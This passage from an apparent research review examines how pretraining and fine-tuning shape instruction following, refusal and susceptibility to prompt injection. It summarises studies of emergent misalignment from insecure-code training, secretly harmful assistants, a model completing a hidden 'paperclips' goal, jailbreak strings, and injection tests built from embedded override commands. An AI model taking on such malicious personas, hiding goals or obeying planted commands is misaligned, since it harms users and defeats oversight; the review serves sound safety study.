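Response tuning still shows the model a broad range of good answers. To test whether that breadth is necessary, Hewitt and colleagues tuned the same base models on one narrow task at a time and then gave them general instructions. They also tried a method with no training, described below.

| Adaptation | What the model learned to produce | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
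|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Response tuning | 1,030 varied answers, without the requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Mathematics | Worked solutions to 1,000 word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poetry | 571 poems, given their titles | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Code | 374 short Python programs, given a description | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 1,000 recipes, given the name of the dish | 14.6% | 21.5% |
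| Chess | 1,000 games, given the players' ratings | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules | – | 24.4% | Not tested |

Asked about US state names, a model tuned only on poems explained where the names come from rather than writing a poem. The model tuned on mathematics used the notation of its training data when an instruction resembled a word problem. It answered most other instructions normally, except that it ended with four hash signs and a number, as every solution in the mathematics set does. So a model can follow a wide range of instructions without being tuned on a wide range of good answers.

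The quality was clearly lower than after response tuning. Most of these tasks also included requests: the poetry inputs were "Write a poem called" followed by a title, and the code inputs asked for a function. The models could have learned from them that text after a request should fulfil it, and then applied this to other requests. Piet and colleagues' defence, Jatmo, relies on narrowly tuned models not following new instructions, but its training inputs contain only data, so these results suggest that it could fail but don't show that it does.

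A change of genre prior explains the pattern fairly well. Poems and worked solutions have little in common except that both fulfil a request in the preceding text. Tuning on either could make the category "request followed by fulfilment" more probable, while the details of the request still determine what kind of text comes next. A chess record doesn't belong to this category, since two player ratings are not a request. The chess-tuned models responded to almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suggest instead that this happens because chess games begin with one of very few moves, so the model learns to output those moves whatever the prompt.

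However, the genre account did not predict this result. If the poetry-tuned model had answered every question with a poem, the account could have explained that too, because the model might have inferred that every document was a poetry collection. The result would count as evidence for claim B only if the account specified in advance how broad a category a model will infer from a given training set.

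The method without training tests how complicated the step from base model to instruction follower has to be. Lin and colleagues found that a base model would choose the same token as a tuned one at 77.7% of the positions in a good response. According to the review in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), most of the changes affected stylistic words, such as transitions. But even a small number of changes may still be complicated. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, yet working out which of the other moves to change could be very hard.

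They therefore wrote an adapter by hand. At each step it gives every token w a score and adjusts the base model's probabilities:

p_adapted(w | text) ∝ p_base(w | text) × exp(score(w))

Three rules set the scores:

- The score of the token that ends the response rises steadily with length, up to 15 at 250 tokens.
- Fifteen tokens get a fixed bonus or penalty. "Should", for example, gets −6, which divides its weight by about 400. Angle brackets, "I", "We" and "What" also get penalties, while formatting symbols and the exclamation mark get small bonuses.
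- Words that have already appeared get −1.5, which divides their weight by about 4.5.

With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons against its instruction-tuned version, about the same as the best narrowly tuned Llama. In the published code, the repetition rule also applies to words in the instruction, which discourages the model from echoing the request. The adapter's output doesn't otherwise depend on the request, so the relevance of the answers came from the base model.

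The penalised tokens fit the genre account. An angle bracket would start another role tag, and "What" would often start another question, so penalising them makes the model less likely to continue the text as a list of prompts. But removing this rule lowered the win rate least, to 16.3%, compared with 14.3% without the repetition rule and 10.4% without the rule that ends the response. Ending the response could count as part of the genre, since a list of requests would continue where an answer stops. Repetition looks more like a general weakness of models that always output the most probable token.

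The answers were also not very good. Hewitt and colleagues print three and consider only one, an explanation of kickball, really good. They doubt that narrow tuning teaches models these particular rules. The adapter shows only that some simple change is enough to produce instruction following, which makes it less surprising that such different kinds of training have the same effect.

### Refusals

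An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, independently developed response tuning and tried it on four newer base models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral families. People as well as a language model judged the results. The human evaluators rejected 94% to 99% of the untuned models' replies to 805 instructions. They rejected 2% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies after response tuning on the answers in Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 examples, and 1% after ordinary instruction tuning. With Dolly, a smaller hand-written dataset, the rejection rates were 13% after response tuning and 3% after instruction tuning.

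Paired examples did improve precision. On instructions that combine several requirements, the untuned Llama model met 36% of the requirements. Training on Alpaca raised this to 69% with response tuning and 77% with instruction tuning.

In a further test, An and colleagues replaced the answers with 1,000 passages from news articles, which GPT-4o had first rewritten in a "friendly and conversational assistant style". Llama-3.1-8B then explained how bees make honey and how to cook an omelette, in the concise style of a news report. GPT-4 rated its responses 3.24 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.12 for the untuned model and 3.70 after response tuning on LIMA. Some of the improvement may come from the assistant style, so the result doesn't show that almost any coherent prose is enough.

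A model could learn to produce answer-like text that depends little on the request. To test this, An and colleagues added up to 500 refusals to 1,000 ordinary answers, again without the requests. Each refusal gave a reason, for instance that the model could not help with harming animals. The researchers then tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that used similar words.

Gemma-2-9B, trained on Alpaca answers and 500 refusals without the corresponding requests, refused 88% of the harmful requests and 32% of the harmless ones. When training included the requests, it refused 92% and 28%. Without the 500 refusals, the response-tuned model refused 42% and 17%. Training on responses that included refusals therefore produced a model that mostly refused where refusal was appropriate, although no training example had shown it a harmful request. The explanations in the refusals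 helped somewhat, because they name the kind of request being refused.

On the genre account, training made refusals more probable overall, and the model had already learned which requests tend to be refused. But the effect varied widely between models. In the same set-up, Mistral-7B refused 49% of harmful requests after response tuning and 89% after instruction tuning, and Gemma-2-2B refused 45% and 90%. With LIMA answers, however, Llama-3.1-8B refused 85% after response tuning and 77% after instruction tuning.

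So for some models, training on requests paired with responses matters far more for learning what to refuse than for learning to answer. Resisting prompt injection resembles refusal in that the model has to treat some requests differently from others. A model may learn to answer requests almost entirely from pretraining and still need explicit examples to learn when not to.

### Prompts instead of training

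If the ability is already in the base model, a suitable prompt should bring it out without changing the parameters. An and colleagues gave two base models a prompt that introduced a list of an AI assistant's responses, then showed three answers and one refusal. The models handled new queries about as well as when the prompt also included the queries that those responses addressed. They did much worse when the prompt contained only the new question and the labels "Query" and "Answer".

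This comes closer to a pure change of genre than any of the tuning experiments, because only the surrounding document differs. But the prompt also told the model to be helpful, honest and safe, so part of its success could be due to those instructions rather than to the kind of document the examples suggested.

Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tested whether instruction tuning adds abilities that prompting cannot reach. They tuned 90 models, mainly versions of Llama 2, and compared them with the corresponding base models prompted with solved examples. The tuned and base models tended to do well and badly on the same tasks. On the tasks least like the tuning data, the tuned models solved nothing that the prompted base models could not. Replacing informative labels such as "Premise" with generic ones such as "Input 1" made both kinds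 of model perform worse.

The correlation alone proves little, because some tasks are easier than others for any model. The absence of newly solved tasks is more informative, but it comes from a handful of tasks and fairly small models. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) separates ability from expression more directly. It tested how well OLMo 2 models, a later version of OLMo, keep track of objects in a story. Instruction tuning improved the models' answers to questions about the story without improving their tracking of objects. Accuracy rose by up to 52 percentage points when the test asked an explicit question, but it did not improve on an implicit version of the task, where the smallest model fell from 88.5% to 78.0%.

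Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, object to studying base models this way. They argue that a base model's task is to produce plausible text, so neither its right answers nor its wrong ones show what it can do. A textbook may print a wrong answer to explain the mistake, and a base model that continues a question in the same way has not failed at its task.

Thirteen base models, including Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, were tested on prompts such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore,". Most models usually concluded that Ann had lunch, which doesn't follow. They completed valid arguments just as readily, and copying the other half of the first sentence would produce both results.

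This is a good reason to distrust base models' scores on reasoning tests, but it barely weakens claim A. Claim A is that pretraining teaches which response belongs to which request, not that base models are trying to be helpful. The genre hypothesis starts from the same observation, that a base model gives a correct answer only where the document makes one likely. The objection is more serious for claim B. Chan and colleagues argue that tuning gives a model a different objective, so we can't assume that a chat model produces its answers by the same mechanism as the base model. The response-tuning results don't resolve this objection, because they show where the ability came from, not how the chat model uses it.

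### What the base models had already read

The main objection to all these experiments is that the pretraining data may already have contained instruction data, in which case response tuning merely revives earlier instruction tuning. Such data could have been included by accident, through chatbot conversations that people post online.

Meta has not published Llama 2's pretraining data, so its results are not enough to answer the objection. But OLMo's developers did not deliberately add instruction data to its pretraining, and it gained as much as Llama 2 from response tuning and more from training on mathematics. An and colleagues also tried response tuning on OLMo-7B and got a win rate of 37%. The response-tuned model refused 68% of one set of harmful requests, compared with 97% after instruction tuning.

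Deliberate instruction data is therefore not necessary for the effect. The comparison cannot rule out accidental data, since a large collection of web pages may contain chatbot conversations that nobody noticed. An and colleagues argue that their base models would have responded properly from the start if their pretraining data had contained much text in the chat format. This argument is weak because the corpus could contain too little of such text to determine the default continuation but enough to teach the link between requests and answers.

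An and colleagues suggest that models also learn to follow instructions from the question-and-answer threads common in pretraining data, such as those on Stack Exchange. LIMA takes some of its examples from the same site, so the pretraining data may have included some of those answers below their original questions. That would make response tuning easier, but it would support the view that models learn instruction following from ordinary web pages.

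Newer base models are harder to interpret because, as Chan and colleagues note, developers often mix instruction data into pretraining, deliberately or not. Test questions used to evaluate models can also end up in the training data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that this kind of contamination, which is difficult to prove, confounded many early reinforcement learning results on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 base models. *Gaperon* (2025) traced questions and answers from MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark, to a website whose content went into OLMo 2's open pretraining data. A page of exam questions with answers is an ordinary document but also very close to instruction data, so there may be no sharp line between the two in text from the modern web.

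### Models trained on old books

One way around this is to use text from before chatbots existed. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) pretrained TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model, on English text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from digitised books. They then fine-tuned it on about 1,000 examples. Claude Opus, a modern chat model, wrote the instructions, but each response used only words from a passage written before 1914, apart from a short list of function words.

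In the clearest comparison, Luo and colleagues asked both models about 576 historical events from before the cutoff and counted the answers that gave correct information beyond what was in the question. The base model did this for 6.1% of the events and the tuned model for 20.5%. A thousand examples can hardly have taught the model that much history, so tuning must mostly have made it use information it had learned in pretraining to answer questions.

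TypewriterLM's general ability to follow instructions was modest. On 376 suitable AlpacaEval prompts, it won 46.5% of comparisons against GPT-1900, another model trained on old text, whose developer had tuned it on responses written freely by modern models. But GPT-1900 is a weak opponent, meeting only 15.4% of requirements under strict scoring on a test that a program can check. TypewriterLM did not score significantly differently on that test.

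In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a larger model of this kind, with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. They first tuned it on instructions and responses extracted from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its replies and trained it to produce more like the ones Claude preferred. During this second stage, Claude's average rating of its instruction following rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.

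The starting score of 2.0 is a problem for a strong version of claim A. If models learned instruction following as well from old books as from the web, tuning on cookbooks and manuals should have brought out more of it. But the model may have been too weak in general, since scanning errors make old text much less efficient to learn from. The test tasks, such as summarising documents and holding a conversation, are also more like a web forum than an etiquette manual.

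Both collections contain some text from after their cutoff dates. TypewriterLM picked up some information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which Luo and colleagues traced to a long-running journal that library records list under its starting year. Talkie picked up information about the United Nations. Such leaks come from misdated or later-edited publications, which are unlikely to contain chatbot conversations.

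These models are strong evidence that instruction following doesn't depend entirely on chatbot data in the corpus. But both teams tuned on complete pairs of requests and answers, from which the models could have learned some of the link between the two. The results therefore don't show that models learn this link as well from old text as from modern text. Response tuning would separate what the models learned in pretraining from what they learned from the pairs, but neither team reports trying it.

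The models needed for that experiment are already available. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page offers the untuned model and a modern twin with the same architecture, trained with the same amount of computation but on web text. Researchers could tune both on the same answers, without the requests, and compare how well they follow instructions. If both improved about equally, removing chatbot conversations from pretraining data would do little to stop models from learning to follow instructions. Developers would also have to remove cookbooks, letters, catechisms and most other text in which one person asks and another replies.

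## Generalisation studies: how fine-tuning changes what kind of text a model expects

Response tuning teaches a base model to answer requests by training it only on responses, so it must work mainly by changing what the model expects to come next. It could do this by making some kinds of text learned in pretraining more likely and others less likely, or by building a new mechanism. The difference matters for prompt injection because an attacker's cues can make a suppressed kind of text likely again, whereas a new mechanism might track where each passage came from.

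Generalisation studies address the question indirectly by training a model on a narrow set of examples and checking what else changes. The side effects indicate what the model inferred from those examples.

### The persona selection model

The fullest statement of the reweighting idea is the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in February 2026. It treats the Assistant as a character in a text that the model is writing. Given a training example with input x and output y, the theory asks what sort of character would respond to x with y, and predicts that training will make the Assistant more like that character. For each possible character h, we can write this as

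new weight of h ∝ old weight of h × p(y | x, h)

In one experiment, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but gave it no examples of Pangolin doing so. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German. Models also behave in ways that no developer is likely to have rewarded. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model filled in "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about AI takeover.

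Marks and colleagues concede that some behaviour doesn't look like that of any character. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Researchers have also found meaningless strings of text that make models comply with harmful requests, and it is hard to see why gibberish would make a character more compliant. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is still portraying the Assistant, but badly, like an actor given contradictory stage directions.

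That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since any behaviour that fits no character can count as a bad performance. It also limits how much the theory can explain about security, because an attacker who can exploit a bug of this kind doesn't need to change the character or genre that the model infers.

### Archaic bird names

Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model was trained to use archaic names for birds. The model then answered other questions as if it were in the 19th century. For example, it gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889.

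The formula above offers an explanation. Writers who used those names mostly lived in the 19th century. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts with odds of 1 to 999 that the Assistant belongs to that period, and that each archaic name is 20 times more likely to come from such a writer than from a modern one. Three names multiply the odds by 8,000, to about 8 to 1.

However, the training examples fit a modern assistant that uses old names for birds equally well, so they are not evidence against it. The model can only favour the 19th-century writer if it gave that hypothesis more weight before fine-tuning. It plausibly did, because old books are common in pretraining data and modern writers with this one habit are rare. The result therefore depends on the model's priors as much as on the examples, and nobody knew those priors before running the experiment.

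This result bears more directly on genre than most work on personas does. Marks and colleagues describe the change as a belief that the Assistant lives in the 19th century. The model may instead have come to expect text from a 19th-century document, whoever is speaking, which would also produce the answer "38".

### Insecure code

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code can make it broadly malicious, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced it at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security vulnerability. They gave it 44 unrelated prompts, such as "If you were ruler of the world, what are some things you'd do?", and looked for answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal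 or unethical acts.

The effect extends beyond code. Training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance produced more misalignment than training on insecure code did, while good advice on the same subjects produced none. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues measured the effect in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). They trained each on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. After this training, between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to eight open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good advice.

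According to the persona selection model, someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on each example of such code gives malicious characters more weight. This explanation fits Wang and colleagues' finding that training on 200 benign examples completely suppressed the misalignment. So few examples could hardly build a helpful character from nothing, but they could restore the weight of one that already existed. By the same reasoning, the malicious character probably remains available after the benign training.

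Two other findings are harder to explain. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports emergent misalignment after training on harmless examples in which the assistant expressed unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. It is not obvious why someone with these tastes would be malicious. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the same insecure-code training made some pretraining checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer, and that the direction changed repeatedly over the course of pretraining. Reweighting could explain this if the checkpoints associated insecure code with different characters, but then we could not predict from a dataset's content alone what a model will learn from it.

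The form of the training examples also matters. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the models' misaligned-persona features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on 1,000 of these documents, presented as the assistant's answers, did not produce a coherent misaligned model. Even with cleaned-up text, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time. Training the same model on new requests and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from this material gave a rate of 10.4%, with under 10% of answers incoherent. Similar pairs based on random documents gave 4.0%.

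One interpretation is that the model had already learned about villains, and only the rewritten pairs gave it evidence that the Assistant is one. That would fit the genre hypothesis well, since a villain in a story is little evidence about who answers questions in a chat. But the rewritten pairs also had the style of machine-generated text, and the experiment does not separate the effect of that style from the effect of the question-and-answer format.

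### Inoculation prompting

If training examples work as evidence, changing the context of an example should change what the model learns from it, even when the output stays the same. This happens with insecure code. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, for instance for a security class, the model learns to write it without becoming broadly malicious.

To see why, suppose that a helpful assistant would insert a vulnerability that nobody asked for in 1 answer out of 1,000, and a malicious one in 1 out of 2. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds of malice by 500. If the user has asked for insecure code, the helpful assistant might supply it 90% of the time and the malicious one 95%. The same answer now multiplies the odds by only about 1.06. (All these numbers are invented.)

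Tan and colleagues turned this into a general method called inoculation prompting. They train the model with a short system prompt that elicits the unwanted trait, then test it without that prompt. In GPT-4.1, the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated the emergent misalignment caused by training on three datasets, including insecure code and the unusual tastes. The models still wrote insecure code without the prompt, so they had learned the narrow behaviour.

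This prompt works slightly differently from a request for insecure code. The code still looks malicious, but the prompt has already attributed the malice to a particular character, so the example is weak evidence about the default Assistant.

The meaning of the added text matters. A detailed prompt about subtle errors in code also worked, while a similarly worded prompt that did not mention errors had no effect. In a simpler experiment, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. Without inoculation, the model learned both habits. When the training prompt told it to respond in Spanish, it later answered in capitalised English 35% of the time, or 75% if the test prompt added "Be concise".

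A further experiment by Tan and colleagues shows that the effect depends on what the model already associates with the context. They first taught the model that "Alice" speaks German and "Bob" speaks Spanish, then trained it on more German answers. When these answers were labelled "You are Alice", the model still answered as Bob in Spanish, but when they were labelled "You are a helpful assistant", it answered as Bob in German. Without the first stage of training, the Alice label did not stop the German from spreading to other contexts.

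Their own explanation is that an inoculation prompt makes the target output less surprising to the model, and training changes a model less when it already gives the target output a high probability. In a second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) likewise found that prompts that elicit the bad behaviour more strongly during training suppress it better afterwards. However, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to elicit misalignment, possibly because the model refused. The explanation based on surprise is compatible with the one based on character, since an output is unsurprising when the context already accounts for it. But it doesn't require the model to represent a character or a genre, so the success of inoculation is not strong evidence that the model does.

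Inoculation can also leave some misaligned behaviour in the model. Models trained on insecure code written for educational purposes behaved well under the default system prompt. When Tan and colleagues added the line "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", the models sometimes gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The same line had no such effect on the original model. The training had tied the misaligned behaviour to a context, so restoring part of that context brought some of the behaviour back.

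Training against prompt injection could have the same weakness. A model trained on many examples of ignoring planted commands could learn to ignore commands in all retrieved text, or only in text that resembles the training attacks. This is an extrapolation, because none of these experiments used embedded instructions.

### Old representations and new ones

Reweighting requires that the relevant characters exist before fine-tuning. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for them in 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. At each checkpoint, they computed steering vectors for different characters, including an evil one. A usable vector existed after 0.22% of pretraining. Steering the finished chat model with vectors from early checkpoints still made it more evil, sycophantic or impolite.

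Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text, then applied it to the fine-tuned models. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. In pretraining documents, the feature activates on quotations from morally questionable characters.

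Both studies show that post-trained models still use representations from pretraining. Neither is a good test of whether post-training adds new ones, because both looked for representations that pretraining had already produced. Marks and colleagues raise the same concern about interpretability research in general.

In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) tested the link from the other direction. Amram used a system prompt to give a chat model a secret desire to harm the user, but told it to act helpfully. The model then answered everyday moral questions, and Amram removed any suspicious answers. Amram then used the base model to calculate how probable each remaining answer was after a description of a secretly harmful assistant and after a neutral description.

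Over sets of 30 answers, the ratio of these probabilities separated the secretly harmful model from an ordinary one with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The chat model itself scored 0.36 when asked directly, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.48. So the base model's expectations about such a character match subtle features of how a chat model plays it. However, the character came from a system prompt, and the method failed when the secretly harmful model produced lists of numbers instead of prose.

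Marks and colleagues disagree with a stricter version of the reweighting idea, in which a fine-tuned model is still a pure predictor of text and the training examples are extra evidence. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message saying that it would get a pleasant task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, even though it was completing the user's words rather than its own. Across 50 variants of this test, the base model usually gave both outcomes about equal probability. However, post-training may add few internal features. In one study, the added features made up less than 1% of the total.

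### Ordinary text in a chat model

The most direct evidence about genre, as opposed to persona, comes from giving chat models text that doesn't look like a chat. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without any role tags, it continued with the formatting code of a Jupyter notebook, a type of file that programmers use. Post-training had taught it to fulfil requests in chats, but without the tags it apparently treated this one as a line inside a notebook file.

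Role tags do not always prevent this. When a user's message consisted only of `{prompt}`, Claude Opus 4.5 responded with many lines of Python. Programmers use `{prompt}` as a placeholder for a user's message, and the model seems to have responded as if it were in the middle of a script. Here a post-trained model mistook the genre of its input, even inside the chat format. However, this is a single anecdote, and the message contained no command to obey.

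In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave 16 models the first 500 words of texts from many genres, in English and Czech, and compared the models' continuations with the rest of each original. Base models continued the text, but instruction-tuned models tended to treat it as a problem to solve, for instance by summarising it, rating it or answering questions in it, so the researchers had to add a system prompt telling these models to continue in the same style.

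Instruction tuning therefore changes what a model does by default with text given without explanation. This resembles the instruction-tuning account of prompt injection, in which models learn to look for something to act on anywhere in their input. But the users in this experiment had set no other task, so answering a question in the text was a reasonable guess at what they wanted, whereas in a prompt injection the model abandons a task it already has.

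Even with the system prompt, most models' English continuations drifted towards a more informational style with more explicit references, but their level of narrative changed little. Some models matched the original style closely, so tuning does not necessarily destroy a model's ability to write in other genres. The tuned models received an instruction that the base models did not need, which makes it harder to attribute differences between them to training alone.

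Models can also apply habits from post-training where they don't fit. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes an automated search for such cases in seven chat models. In the "code" category, the search succeeded in 47% of its attempts on Tülu 3 and in none on GPT-5.1. Because the search was designed to find failures, these rates are a poor guide to everyday use. Still, models seem to learn when to use a behaviour from imperfect cues, and they could come to obey a command on a web page in the same way.

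### An instruction against a pattern

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, measured how easily a pattern in the prompt overrides an explicit instruction. In one version, the user told the model to answer every question with "USA". The researchers then inserted 1 to 50 scripted exchanges in which the assistant answered "EU", and checked how the model answered next. Other versions required varied answers, such as translating each question into Russian after a series of French translations.

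The table shows how often models followed the instruction, averaged over all lengths of the pattern.

| Model | Fixed answer | Varied answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 4% |
| Hermes-4 70B with reasoning | 68% | 60% |
| Average of the 13 main models | 27% | 43% |

Chat models thus still have a strong tendency to continue patterns. But the range from 1% to 99% is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining permanently sets this tendency. Llama 3.3 still followed the fixed-answer instruction 95% of the time after 50 contrary examples, and neither its size nor its general ability explains why. The cause is probably something in its training, but Camassa and Shiller could not identify it.

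Copying explains part of the result better than genre does. Models resisted the pattern less when the answer was a single word or phrase, even if they had to read and classify each question to produce it. They resisted more when they had to write varied sentences, even ones unrelated to the questions. It is unclear why repeated wording would matter so much if models were inferring what kind of conversation they were in.

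Continuing the pattern can be reasonable. After 43 French translations, Hermes-4's reasoning was that the user had probably meant French all along, and a user who sees that many French answers without objecting may well want French. In another case, the model's reasoning identified "USA" as the correct answer, but it then output "EU", which can't be justified by a similar inference about what the user wanted.

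The pattern was in the assistant's own turns, as it was in Bigelow and colleagues' persona experiments. A command planted in a web page cannot appear in those turns.

### Reinforcement learning

Most of these results come from models fine-tuned on fixed examples. Reinforcement learning gives a model only a score for each output, which carries much less information about what character to play. Wang and colleagues nevertheless produced emergent misalignment by rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini for bad answers. The model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". A score could have this effect if the model had already learned such characters, so the result favours the reweighting explanation.

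In the open OLMo models, preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, had more effect than reinforcement learning. It raised OLMo 3.1 32B's rate of instruction following in Camassa and Shiller's test from 4% to 11% for fixed answers and from 4% to 22% for varied ones. Reinforcement learning after that produced no further increase. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that preference tuning accounted for most of the suppression of unwanted personas in OLMo-3-7B.

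These findings may not apply to models trained with far more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can build abilities without pretraining, since networks that start from random parameters can learn superhuman chess and Go from it alone. Marks and colleagues expect that scaling it up will give models more opportunity to learn behaviour that does not come from a persona, but they did not notice their theory becoming less useful during 2025, when such training grew substantially.

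They also describe a case between reweighting and building from scratch. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows only those up to 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn a version of Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, both characters come from pretraining, but the rule for switching between them is new. A model could similarly learn a rule that uses role tags to decide which text counts as a request, while everything it does with that text still comes from pretraining.

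## Behavioural tests: injection in models without instruction tuning

The most direct way to check whether prompt injection comes from pretraining is to attack models that have had no instruction tuning. Researchers have tested base models, base models tuned for a single task, and base and chat versions of the same model.

Prompt injection means something slightly different for a base model, which has no user to serve and no role tags separating the task from the text to be processed. The prompt must set up the task in plain text, usually with a one-line explanation and a few solved examples. An injection succeeds if the model carries out a command in the next piece of text instead of processing that text as in the examples.

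### Copying sentences that contain commands

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest for tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks, chosen from 99 submissions. One is a prompt injection task with 1,000 examples.

Each prompt begins with an instruction to repeat or capitalise some sentences without following any instructions in them. Several solved examples follow, then a sentence containing a command, such as to forget the task and list the seven dwarves. The correct output is that sentence, capitalised if the task requires it. Human checkers agreed with the intended answer on every example they saw.

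Six of the model series had no training beyond pretraining: GPT-2, GPT-3, Meta's OPT, an unreleased Anthropic series, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Across the contest, the models' training used between 10^18 and 10^23 FLOPs (floating-point operations, a measure of computation). Performance on the injection task improved up to about 10^21 FLOPs. Beyond that, it worsened in every series, including the purely pretrained ones.

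McKenzie and colleagues explain the curve in terms of ability. The smallest models cannot reliably copy a sentence. Models trained with around 10^21 FLOPs can follow the pattern in the examples, and larger ones start to follow the command instead.

If that is right, instruction tuning is not necessary for prompt injection. Chatbot transcripts in the training data are also an unlikely cause, because all six pretrained series predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

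The worst-scoring models at large scale came from two tuned series. OpenAI's FeedME series consisted of GPT-3 models tuned on highly rated model outputs, and the other series consisted of Anthropic models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. On the face of it, the tendency came from pretraining and post-training strengthened it.

### What the loss does and doesn't measure

The way this task is scored makes that reading less certain. McKenzie and colleagues measured the loss on the start of the correct output, not how often models followed the command. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that text. In their printed example, the scored text is only "Ignore", the first word of the sentence to be copied.

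The loss can rise without any change in behaviour. If the probability of the right word falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but the right word is still the most likely one. If the probability falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the loss rises from 2.3 to 6.9, although the model would almost always have failed anyway. McKenzie and colleagues note this second possibility, that larger models may just become more confident in wrong answers.

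An average loss can even rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose one model gives the right word a probability of 0.6 in every example. Another gives it 0.99 in nine examples out of ten and 0.0001 in the tenth. If we sample their outputs, the second model starts correctly 89% of the time and the first only 60%. Yet the second has the worse average loss, 0.93 against 0.51, because of the few examples on which it is confidently wrong. (These numbers are invented.)

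The loss also does not show where the probability went. It may have gone to the first dwarf's name, but it could also have gone to a comment on the strange request or to a different answer format.

The result for the tuned models is especially hard to interpret. FeedME and the Anthropic models also showed the strongest decline on another contest task, in which the model must repeat a sentence containing a small mistake, such as a typo. That task contains no embedded command, so these models may have become worse at exact copying in general. Anthropic had also tuned its models on dialogue, and McKenzie and colleagues did not format the prompts that way, so the unfamiliar format may explain part of the higher loss.

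These objections apply less to the decline in the purely pretrained series, because the format suited those models and several series showed the same downturn. The decline is reasonable evidence that something in the embedded commands distracts larger base models from copying, but weaker evidence that the models carry out the commands.

### Translating questions

In *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection*, Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) had six families of models translate 817 factual questions between English and German, French, Romanian or Russian. In the injected version, each question began with an instruction to answer it instead of translating it. An output counted as a translation if it ended with a question mark.

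GPT-3 and its instruction-tuned counterpart InstructGPT each came in four sizes. When they translated injected questions from English into German or French, accuracy peaked at the second or third size and then fell sharply. This resembles the curve from the Inverse Scaling Prize, and here the drop appears in the text the models produced. But two later tuned models of the largest size, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, reversed the decline. T5 and its tuned version FLAN-T5 showed no clear trend.

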